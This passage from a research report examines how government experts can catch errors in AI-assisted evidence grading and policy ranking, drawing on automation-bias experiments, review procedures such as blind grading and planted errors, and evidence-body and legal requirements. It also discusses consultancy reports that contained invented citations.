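That comes to £43 if the tool is wrong 23.3% of the time, £200 if it is wrong 5% of the time and £1,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves in general that if pay depends only on accuracy, this cost grows without limit as errors become rarer.

Civil servants rarely get bonuses for accurate evidence grades, but they face the same problem of staying attentive when errors are rare. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of the errors makes one correction for every 200 grades checked, and will probably check the 190th grade less carefully than the first.

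According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of the research, an organisation may delay a better tool, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable tool that keeps people engaged. The organisation would do better with a tool whose weak points are predictable, because people can then save their effort for the cases where it is likely to fail. This argument comes from a model of incentives, and the summary includes no measurements of real reviewers.

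People may also stop checking a tool even when they have no evidence that it is reliable. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people logic puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Across three experiments with 1,372 people, participants consulted it on more than half of the puzzles.

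*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved about 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was right and about 31% when it was wrong. Once they had opened the chat, they followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an answer instead of working one out, and they distinguish it from using a calculator for one step of one's own reasoning.

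Even with surrender, access to the chatbot would raise overall accuracy at those rates as long as the chatbot was right more than about 38% of the time. If it was right 77% of the time, people would solve about 62% of the puzzles, which is better than they did alone but worse than the chatbot. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average across very different tasks.

In the third experiment, half of the participants got 20 cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others. People can therefore check more than they usually do, although even this group accepted most of the wrong advice, and the experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. The participants were solving short puzzles for small sums, whereas officials have more at stake and can consult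 the original study.

### Should experts confirm every judgement?

Nesta said that experts would always need to validate the results of the first version of Policy Atlas. There are good arguments for this. A department can't know in advance which grades are wrong. If several departments use the same tool, an unchecked error can affect all of them at once, whereas analysts working separately would make different mistakes. An expert who has confirmed a grade should also be able to explain it to a minister.

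The opposing view is that routine review of a better system adds errors and costs money. Vaccaro and colleagues' average result supports this view, as do the recruiters who were 74% accurate when using a tool that was 85% accurate alone. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also tried less hard when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide alone when it was confident.

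Both sides could accept the override formula but disagree about the numbers to put into it. For whole grades of evidence, published agreement rates are mostly 40% to 65%, which supports review. If a tool is right 60% of the time and reviewers correct half of its errors, review lowers overall accuracy only if they also wrongly change more than a third of its right answers.

Reviewers have less room for error on the parts of a grade that the tool usually gets right. URSE, the experimental GRADE tool, was right 97% of the time about whether there were enough participants, but only 73% of the time about risk of bias. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors can wrongly change up to 18% of the correct risk-of-bias ratings and still improve the result, but only 1.5% of the correct judgements about participants. Looking up a number in the study is less risky than asking an expert to reconsider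 the judgement from scratch. It will seldom introduce errors, so the main objection to it is the time it takes.

These comparisons assume that the human grade is correct. Where experts disagree, an override may only replace one defensible answer with another.

Reviewing only low-confidence judgements misses any error the tool makes with high confidence. The model assigned high confidence to its wrong label for the professor's overview of loan schemes, so a rule based on confidence would have excluded that label from review. A department should therefore also review high-confidence judgements that could change which policies it chooses.

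Better measurements would narrow the dispute but not end it, because the two sides may also weigh errors differently. One department might accept a few more errors overall to avoid funding a policy that doesn't work, while another might worry more about rejecting a good one. They could make different decisions about review even if they agreed on every accuracy figure.

People may also disagree about what accountability requires. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation, in which case the useful comparison is between a person using AI and a person working alone. Some people would go further and say no public decision should depend on a judgement that nobody has personally examined, even if examining it makes the result slightly less accurate. Critics of routine review can reply that a signature on a grade nobody had time to check offers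 no more protection than the tool alone. They might prefer a named official to answer for the choice of tool, its known error rate and the decision to use it, without confirming every grade. Whether the public should accept that depends on what it is owed, which experiments on accuracy can't settle.

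## Which review procedures help experts catch AI errors?

The best-supported procedure is to have experts make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, although people in the main experiment still missed most of the AI's errors. Showing the source next to each claim seems to work better for catching copying mistakes than mistakes of interpretation. Other procedures, such as sending the most influential grades to experts first, are sensible, but the support for them is mainly arithmetic and judgement.

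### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A tool can hide its grade until the reviewer has entered their own. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step built into a decision to make people think before they settle on an answer. Medicine and aviation have long used others, such as checklists.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing procedures with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Under the forcing procedures, people chose first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

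| What people saw | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion and explanation with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right choices, but people did better still with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the figures, forcing also seems to have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly.

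People rated the forcing versions as more complex. Across the experiment, those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a department shouldn't choose a review procedure based on which one reviewers prefer.

In Cohen and colleagues' small puzzle study, students rated their confidence in their answers before seeing the AI's. When the two answers differed, students switched to the AI's 82% of the time if they had been least confident and 36% if they had been most confident. Committing to an answer first may therefore make reviewers less likely to switch to the AI's, but this helps only when their confidence is justified.

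Officials may need less forcing than online workers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that did not find it gave experts tasks that fitted their work. The comparison is small and uneven, and the radiologists who followed wrong advice about mammograms were also experts.

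For an evidence grade, the reviewer would read the study of households around the income limit, write down a grade and the main reason for it, and only then see the tool's four stars. For a ranking, each expert would choose a top five from an alphabetical list before seeing the tool's order. This takes longer than starting from the tool's draft, so a department may want to do it only for the main study behind each policy.

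### Linking each claim to the passage behind it

In source-linked checking, the tool shows each claim alongside the passage that supports it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used a similar layout with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to decide whether the figure above each table, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

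Workers caught 82% of errors where the AI's figure had the wrong digits and about 77% where it came from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% where the figure was in the right place but broke one of the rules for what counted, even though those rules appeared on every screen.

Every participant saw the source table, so the experiment can't show how much the table helped. It does show that people can miss an error of interpretation even with the source in front of them. In policy work, a wrong sample size is like the experiment's wrong-digit errors, while calling a professor's overview a systematic review is more like its rule-breaking errors.

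One remedy would be to make the tool link each label to the evidence that the label's definition requires. For "systematic review", it would link to the passage describing how the researchers searched for studies. The professor's overview has no such passage, so the tool would have to leave the link empty or attach something irrelevant, and a reviewer could spot either quickly. A ranking could link to the scores that put one policy above another.

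Workers spent an average of 48 seconds on each table after the first three. At that pace, checking five claims for each of 20 policies would take 80 minutes. Passages in evaluation reports will often take longer to understand than a short table.

### Making a wrong grade easy to reject

Beck and colleagues also tested whether people correct the AI less often when correcting it takes more effort. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the correct value.

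Workers who had to enter a value made fewer corrections. They missed more of the AI's errors, but they also rejected fewer of its correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for the workers' characteristics. The paper's abstract emphasises the missed errors and doesn't mention the reduction in false corrections.

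The extra effort could be more useful with a more accurate tool. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so workers had few chances to change correct figures to wrong ones. When a tool is mostly right, reviewers have many more chances to introduce errors, as the override condition shows. But a department that fears funding a bad policy may still want reviewers to raise every doubt.

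An override control can serve both aims if flagging a grade and changing it are separate steps. Flagging a grade should take one click, the same as accepting it. The tool would recalculate the ranking only after a second reviewer had opened the study, entered a new grade and given a reason. Beck and colleagues recommend a similar division of work, in which one group judges the AI's figures and another corrects them, but they did not test it.

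If accepting a grade takes one click and rejecting it requires filling out a form, reviewers in a hurry will have a reason to accept it. When a grade could affect the decision, the department could also ask reviewers who accept it to name the passage that convinced them.

In the experiment, workers who had expressed more negative views of AI a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Their suspicion helped because most of the figures were wrong, so a panel with mixed views of AI seems safer than one made up entirely of sceptics. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no meaningful difference.

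### Showing the case against the AI's answer

A tool could also show reviewers the strongest argument that its grade is wrong. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against a decision after the person has made an initial choice.

Evidence on which review procedures help experts catch AI errors is thin. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, people accepted slightly fewer wrong answers when the explanation argued both sides than when they saw no explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites the meal experiment as showing that people rely less on an AI if they have to consider why it might be wrong, but none of the three cognitive forcing designs in that experiment's published results asked people to do that.

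A language model can also write a fluent case against a correct grade, and a reviewer who can't check the argument may be persuaded by it instead of by the original grade. The tool should therefore give points that the reviewer can look up, such as the page showing how many ineligible households did not respond in the four-star loan study.

For a ranking, the most useful counter-argument is the case for the policy just below the cut-off. An expert might need five or ten minutes to read and check each counter-argument, so it makes sense to write them only for the policies most likely to change places.

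### Choosing what experts review first

If a department can't review every grade in depth, it can start with the tool's least certain grades. Cohen and colleagues tried this kind of rule on answers they had already collected from 20 students. The rule accepted the AI's answer to a visual puzzle when the AI gave one option a much higher probability than the next most likely one. Otherwise, it kept the student's answer.

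The rule raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The whole gain came from keeping more of the AI's correct answers. The share kept rose from 76% to 95%, while the share of wrong answers corrected fell from 37.5% to 31.2%. Cohen and colleagues treat the result as a benchmark, since nobody used the rule while solving the puzzles. They also found that ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers on law-test questions, and a rule like this would have accepted those answers.

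A grade's influence on the shortlist is a useful second test because it doesn't depend on the AI's confidence. An analyst changes each grade in turn, recalculates the list and sees whether the shortlist changes. Suppose the grade for the policy in 18th place has a 40% chance of being wrong, but the policy would miss the shortlist even with a perfect score. Checking that grade can't improve the decision. The grade for the policy in fifth place may have only a 10% chance of being wrong, but an expert should check it first if losing one star would drop the policy from a shortlist of five.

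In a tool such as Policy Atlas, the analyst should also rescore each policy without its highest-scoring document. Without the professor's overview, the score for heat pump loans falls from 5 to 3, which would send the policy's high-confidence but wrong label to a reviewer.

A computer can do these calculations in seconds, so they take almost no expert time. But changing one grade at a time won't reveal cases where two small errors together change the shortlist, or documents the tool never included. The department still needs to check a sample of the excluded documents, and it should send experts a few randomly chosen policies to see what its selection rules miss.

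### Fitting the help to the reviewer

In 2026, Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) announced research on a system that adjusts how much help it gives each person. For each decision, the system can offer no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that reveals both. The choice depends partly on how well the person has done so far and how much they enjoy thinking hard (their "need for cognition").

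The researchers trained the system on decisions by 142 people, then tested it in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. Participants chose between two exercise programmes for fictional people with different health needs. In both experiments, people using the version designed for accuracy made better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, those who most enjoyed thinking hard were right 75% of the time with this version. People alone were right 59% of the time, and the AI alone 71.4%.

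However, the system had information that a real tool would lack. In an early version of the paper, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) explain that they told the system whether each AI recommendation was right, and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The system learned to show recommendations mostly when they were right and to offer no help when they were wrong. There were only two programmes to choose from, so telling the system that a recommendation was wrong also revealed the right answer. The Harvard announcement describes this input as the AI's confidence, which makes the result sound closer to practical use than the early paper supports.

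The manuscript *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who enjoy thinking hard were more than twice as eager as others to seek help when it was optional. A "show the evidence" button may therefore mostly serve reviewers who would have looked anyway, so a policy tool should display the key passage by default.

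In the first experiment, people also followed wrong advice more often when they saw an explanation without a recommendation than when they saw both. So if a tool hides its grade while an expert makes a first judgement, it should hide its explanation too.

A department would find it hard to build a personalised system. The training data covered 24 decisions by each of the 142 people, about 3,400 in total, all with known right answers, and a panel reviewing 20 policies will never produce that much.

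### Planting known errors

A department can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some. An analyst takes studies whose grades experts settled in an earlier review, changes some of the grades, and mixes the studies in with the new ones. Reviewers know that the set includes test studies but not which ones they are. The analyst removes the test studies before anyone calculates the ranking, so they can't affect the decision.

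Beck and colleagues suggest placing deliberate errors throughout a task as a next step. Their results also show how such a test could mislead. If a department planted only errors like the wrong digits, it might find that reviewers catch 82% of them, while they could be missing more than two-thirds of interpretation errors. The department should plant the kinds of error its tool makes. For an evidence grade, these might include a narrative review labelled as a systematic review, or a high grade for a study that lost half its participants. For a ranking, an analyst could swap two policies' scores in a practice list and see whether anyone objects.

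The test also needs correctly graded studies, because a reviewer who rejected every grade would catch every planted error. The main drawback is that experts spend time on studies unrelated to the decision. Small tests provide little evidence. If reviewers catch all four planted errors, the department can be 95% confident only that they catch at least 47% of similar errors.

### What to log

Every review needs a record, even if the reviewer changes nothing. The table gives an invented example of what a department might log for the professor's overview.

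| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI's output | Systematic review, 5 stars, high confidence |
| Reviewer's grade before seeing it | 2 stars |
| Final decision | Narrative review, 2 stars |
| Reason | The full article doesn't describe a search for studies |
| Type of reason | Factual error by the tool |
| Effect on the list | Loans fall from 5 to 3 and drop below grants |
| Time spent | 14 minutes |

The log should also include the tool's version, the reviewer's name and a copy of the tool's rationale, because the tool may produce different text next time. Colleagues can use the type of reason given to decide what to do next. A factual error may affect other documents, so someone should look for similar ones. A disagreement with the scoring rules should go to whoever sets them. A preference for a cheaper policy shouldn't change an evidence grade.

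Logging how each override changes the shortlist shows which overrides mattered. The number of overrides doesn't show this, because a panel could change 30 grades without altering the shortlist, or reverse the decision by changing one.

### Why a low override rate proves little

If a department's reviewers override 5% of a tool's grades, that could mean that the tool is good or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. The table shows two invented departments, each with 1,000 grades to review. In both, reviewers who catch an error replace it with the right grade.

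| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong grades from the tool | 40 | 240 |
| Wrong grades that reviewers corrected | 32 | 36 |
| Right grades that reviewers changed | 18 | 14 |
| Total overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong grades after review | 26 | 218 |

Both departments have an override rate of 5%, but B ends up with more than eight times as many wrong grades. Test items with known answers would tell the two apart through a pair of measures:

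detection rate = planted errors caught ÷ planted errors

false override rate = right test grades changed ÷ right test grades

If test items are as hard as real ones, A's detection rate will be around 80% and B's around 15%. Their false override rates will both be close to 2%. The department can then estimate how often the tool is wrong:

tool's error rate = (override rate − false override rate) ÷ (detection rate − false override rate)

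This gives 4% for A and 24% for B, which match the table. The estimate becomes unreliable when the detection rate is close to the false override rate, because the reviewers are then hardly distinguishing right grades from wrong ones.

Time spent is a weaker measure. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers spent an average of 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they judged incorrectly. Once the researchers accounted for other characteristics, slower workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Time is most useful for identifying reviews that were too fast to be real, such as approving a 60-page evaluation in 40 seconds. A reviewer who takes 20 minutes may still miss the problem.

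### A protocol for 20 policies

Suppose a department has a list of 20 ranked policies, money for five of them, and four experts for six hours each. For each policy, an analyst outside the panel picks the study that most affects its score. The analyst then adds eight test studies from an older review in the same field, four of which have wrong grades. That makes 28 studies, or seven for each expert.

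The times below are planning assumptions and add up to 24 expert hours.

| Step | What the experts do | Expert time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose first | Name policies they expect to see, pick a top five from an alphabetical list, and agree the smallest effect worth paying for | 2 h | Experiments support judging first, but on simpler tasks; the rest is judgement |
| 2. Grade blind | Grade each study with the tool's grade and rationale hidden, at 10 minutes per study | 4 h 40 min | Experiments on simpler tasks |
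| 3. Compare | See the tool's grade and source passages, then accept or flag it, at 5 minutes per study | 2 h 20 min | Indirect evidence for source links; one-click flagging is judgement |
| 4. Review eight policies in depth | Two experts work separately on each policy for 40 minutes, check the counter-argument and propose any new grade | 10 h 40 min | Weak evidence for counter-arguments; the rest is judgement |
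| 5. Settle the list | Meet for 45 minutes to resolve disagreements and agree the order | 3 h | Judgement |
| 6. Follow up | Check any document that a correction has made decisive | 1 h 20 min | Judgement |

The analyst chooses the eight policies for step 4. Five are policies whose grades could change the shortlist, starting with those where the tool's confidence is lowest. Two are the policies with the biggest gaps between the expert's blind grade and the tool's, and one is picked at random. If more than five grades could change the shortlist, the department needs more expert time or has to accept that some of those grades will get only the 15 minutes in steps 2 and 3.

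If a flagged grade isn't among the eight, another expert checks it in step 6. If there isn't enough time to check every flagged grade, the department should leave the rest marked as disputed instead of letting the panel guess. In step 5, the panel should settle the evidence grades before it discusses cost or fairness. The analyst can then show ministers the tool's original list, the list with corrected grades and the panel's final order side by side, so they can see which changes came from correcting errors and which from the panel's preferences.

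Four planted errors in one panel are too few to judge its reviewers. After five similar panels, the department would have results for 20 planted errors. If the reviewers had caught 16 of them, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, which would at least rule out a rate like Department B's.

The experiments described here tested these steps separately or not at all, and mostly on people who were not policy experts. The department could use its own test studies to find out whether blind grading is worth the time. Experts would grade a randomly chosen half of the studies blind and see the tool's grade immediately on the rest. After several panels had finished, the department would compare how many planted errors the reviewers caught in each half.

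## What do evidence bodies and governments require of human reviewers?

Evidence bodies hold authors responsible for whatever an AI tool contributes to a review and expect them to declare it, but they have not agreed how much of its output a person has to check. European law is more specific about what a human overseer must be able to do, though it probably doesn't cover a tool that ranks policies. British guidance does cover such tools, but it lets departments decide how much to check.

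### The joint position statement

In November 2025, four organisations that set standards for evidence synthesis published shared rules on AI: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the synthesis. They must use it with human oversight, and they remain accountable for the findings and for the decision to use AI.

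Authors also have to report any AI use that "makes or suggests judgements". The word "suggests" means that a team must report the tool even if a person approved every grade. The rule covers AI that helps to select studies, rate their risk of bias, extract their results or apply GRADE. It also covers AI that drafts text about the overall strength of the evidence or what it implies for decisions. Authors don't generally have to report using AI for spelling and grammar.

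The declaration should give the tool's name, version and date of use, what the authors used it for, why they think it is good enough, and its limitations. A department that followed these rules with Policy Atlas might tell ministers something like this (the numbers are invented, apart from Nesta's 76.7%):

"We used the tool on 5 October to label 140 documents by type of evidence. In the developer's own test, 76.7% of labels were correct. An analyst opened the highest-scoring document for each of the 20 policies and changed three labels. We did not check the other 120 documents."

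The last sentence is probably the most useful one for a minister, and the easiest to leave out.

The rules apply to authors who publish with the four organisations, so they do not bind civil servants. They are still the closest thing to a professional standard for this kind of work.

### What RAISE leaves open

The position statement builds on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations by people from more than 30 organisations. *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning* counts 87 recommendations, 26 of them for teams that develop AI models. The group posted a first version in September 2024 and expanded it into three papers in summer 2025, according to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. The group has since updated the papers twice and submitted them to a journal. The latest version appears to date from April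 2026, judging by *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary by Nested Knowledge, which sells review software.

The third paper sorts uses of AI into five categories. The examples below come from Thomas and Hair and from Nested Knowledge.

| Category | What the reviewer has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Disclose the use and justify it briefly | Rule-based statistical software |
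| Human verification | Check the outputs and describe how | Drafting text |
| Validation within the review | Test the tool on this review and report the test | Screening, data extraction, quality assessment |
| Exploratory and supplementary | Use it only in addition to the normal method | AI search |
| Not acceptable | Don't use it | Combining results across studies with a language model |

Verification is a person checking the tool's outputs, while validation is the team testing the tool and, if it does well enough, relying on outputs that nobody has read. Grading evidence falls under validation. On Nested Knowledge's reading, a team that found a tool's grades adequate within its own review could use the remaining grades without checking each one. However, RAISE also recommends that language models supplement human appraisal, and it warns of a high risk of invented content.

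Cochrane's group for rapid reviews is stricter than the joint statement. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025) tell authors not to automate any step fully and to have a person verify every AI output. The two statements came out in the same month, and Gartlehner is an author of both. A policy team working to a deadline is much more likely to produce a rapid review than a full one, so the stricter rule arguably fits its work better. The group also accepts that human oversight is fallible, citing research in which up to half of the data items people extracted contained errors. It encourages authors to use AI as a second check on a lone reviewer.

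A training exercise by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, shows how much the looser reading can allow. It uses a hypothetical review of public health measures against the effects of climate change, commissioned to inform national policy. The AI tool can make the screening decisions itself if it performs well enough, it flags disagreements, and people can audit every decision.

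"Human oversight" therefore requires less than many readers will assume. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng explains that authors meet this requirement by meeting the other three: taking responsibility, showing that the tool won't compromise the review, and reporting its use. She writes that it is, at its core, about "intentionality and accountability". An official who reads that a list was produced "with human oversight" may picture an expert going through the grades, when the expert might have tested the tool earlier and never looked at this list. That could still be a sensible way to work, but the official needs to know which happened.

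It also depends on someone deciding how accurate a tool has to be. Flemyng says there is no agreement on this, and Cochrane's *Recommendations and guidance on responsible AI in evidence synthesis* acknowledges that there is also no agreement on how correct reviews should be when only people do the work. Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, surveyed 92 people interested in the subject and found that the expected accuracy for AI ratings of risk of bias was 90%. In the tests on randomised trials described earlier, models matched the published ratings between 41% and 70% of the time. The 90% figure is better read as a hope than as a standard, because human reviewers might not agree with one another that often either, and some respondents found the questions confusing.

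Cochrane is trying out recall thresholds in CESAR, a study of AI tools in about 15 review updates. It will stop using a screening tool if the tool's recall is below 80%, or if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. Two tools with the same 90% recall can therefore have different outcomes. A tool that kept 45 of 50 relevant studies would stay in use because its interval reaches about 96%, but one that kept 450 of 500 would be dropped because the larger sample narrows the interval and lowers its upper limit to about 92%. The rule makes sense for deciding whether a tool deserves further testing, but passing it doesn't prove that the tool is good enough for a department to use.

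The published CESAR thresholds cover screening, data extraction and ease of use. None covers evidence grades. Cochrane expects results in the latter part of 2026. (Nested Knowledge makes one of the two tools in the study, which is another reason to treat its account of RAISE with some care.)

Flemyng says that, for now, anyone using a tool based on a language model should check its outputs or validate it within the review as a safeguard. She also lists reasons not to use a tool, including performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies. The 76.7% figure for Policy Atlas is such a claim. A department following RAISE would test the labels on its own documents before relying on them, or check every label that affects a decision.

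### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act describes what an overseer must be able to do in more detail than the evidence bodies do. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stop it. They must also be able to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

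The article requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations to a human decision-maker. A ranked list of policies fits that description well. But awareness is a modest requirement, and the review procedures with the best experimental support change what reviewers do, for instance by having them make their own judgment before seeing the system's.

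Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't set a minimum review time or a share of outputs to check. The Act specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

A tool that ranks policy options probably isn't high-risk under the Act. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants, grading students and deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. Most of these uses affect identifiable people directly. Comparing heat pump loans with heat pump grants is not on the list, even though the choice could affect millions of households. The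 list would cover a council's use of a similar tool to decide which families qualify for housing assistance. The European Commission can extend the list.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A British department that uses a tool for domestic policy would normally fall outside the Act.

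Article 14 is still a useful checklist for buying a tool, but it may not require a way to correct a wrong score for all users. Policy Atlas might already satisfy the wording, because an official can disregard a wrong score there.

### Guidance in the United Kingdom

British departments work under guidance rather than an AI law of this kind. The main document is the Government Digital Service's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government*, published in February 2025. One of its ten principles is that officials should have "meaningful human control at the right stages". It tells teams to test a tool before using it, keep checking it afterwards, and have people validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. It leaves departments to decide which stages are right and whether advice to a minister counts as a high-risk decision.

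Government guidance is more detailed on what to disclose. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives departments a template for publishing information about tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. A department could complete the template without anyone having opened any of the studies. *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning* collected 139 possible items for reporting AI use, including 65 from this standard and 12 from the Playbook.

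*Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation*, a report dated November 2025, gives the most specific British advice on evaluation. Nafizah, Salihu and Jibril of Warwick University wrote it for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. It proposes checklists for evaluators. The report describes these as non-prescriptive, and they are not UKRI policy.

They ask for much more checking than RAISE does. Evaluators would confirm that people had cross-checked any AI scoring or classification and corroborated all AI-generated outputs with human analysis, and that the final conclusions rested on the evaluator's own judgement. A department applying this to 140 labelled documents would need somebody to look at all 140.

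One item is whether the task suits AI because it involves repetitive or large-scale processing "rather than subjective judgement". Labelling documents by study type would mostly meet this test, but deciding whether a body of evidence is strong enough to act on, or ranking policies by how promising they are, would not. Nafizah and colleagues likewise find that language models summarise long documents reliably but are much less dependable at evidence synthesis. They advise UKRI to keep AI out of peer review and final funding decisions.

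Another item recommends a confusion matrix where feasible. This table shows which categories a tool mistakes for which, so one for Nesta's test would show how many of the wrong labels were harmless. Nesta must already have the data to make it.

### Reports with invented references

Two government reports from 2025 show what can happen when nobody does even the simplest check.

The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the computer system that Australia uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The employment department paid about A$440,000 for the report and published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it credited a colleague of his with a preposterous-sounding book he had never heard of. In October, the Associated Press reported that the report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.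 Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee. The corrected version disclosed, as the original had not, that the firm had used the language model GPT-4o.

The other case is closer to policy evidence. In May 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a health workforce plan, for which it had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. The Independent, a local news outlet, found at least four citations to research that did not appear to exist, some of them supporting claims about cost-effectiveness. One credited a real nursing researcher with a paper she had never written. Deloitte said it had used AI to support a small number of citations, but not to write the report.

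In both cases, nobody successfully confirmed before publication that each cited source existed and supported the claim attached to it. Ars Technica counted 141 references in the original Australian report. At two minutes each, looking them all up would have taken less than five hours. That would be enough to catch invented papers, though checking that real sources support the claims takes far longer.

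Deloitte stood by its recommendations in both cases. That may be fair, since a recommendation can be right even if one of its footnotes is wrong. But if a claim stays the same after its source is removed, a reader may reasonably wonder what it was based on. Rudge made a similar complaint about the corrected report, which sometimes replaced a single invented reference with several new ones.

A tool such as Policy Atlas is less likely to invent a source because it retrieves documents from databases before it describes them. It can still attach a wrong finding or label to a real document, and checking that the document exists won't reveal the error.

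### Being accountable and being able to check

In the Australian case, Deloitte was accountable for the report and paid for the errors, and the department had to answer for publishing it. Rudge, who was not accountable for any of it, found the errors because he knew the field, had the reference list and chose to check it.

Most of the rules in this section make sure that someone is accountable for an AI ranking, but they are much less reliable at making sure that person can examine it. A department can make an official accountable with one line in a memo. To examine the ranking, the official also needs the tool's original output, the studies behind it, enough training to judge them, several free hours, and the authority to send the ranking back. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover most of these needs but not the time, and they probably don't apply to these rankings.

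Holding officials accountable does some good even when they have no means to check a tool's work. An official who will have to defend a list has a reason to ask for more time or refuse to sign, and people harmed by a bad decision know whom to hold responsible. But accountability can also move the blame for a tool's errors onto someone who had no realistic chance of finding them. An official with an hour to approve 20 policies has three minutes for each, which isn't enough to check the methods of most evaluations.

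A department can find out fairly easily which kind of oversight it has. It could pick one grade at random from a list an official has already approved and ask that official to show the passage in the study that justifies the grade.
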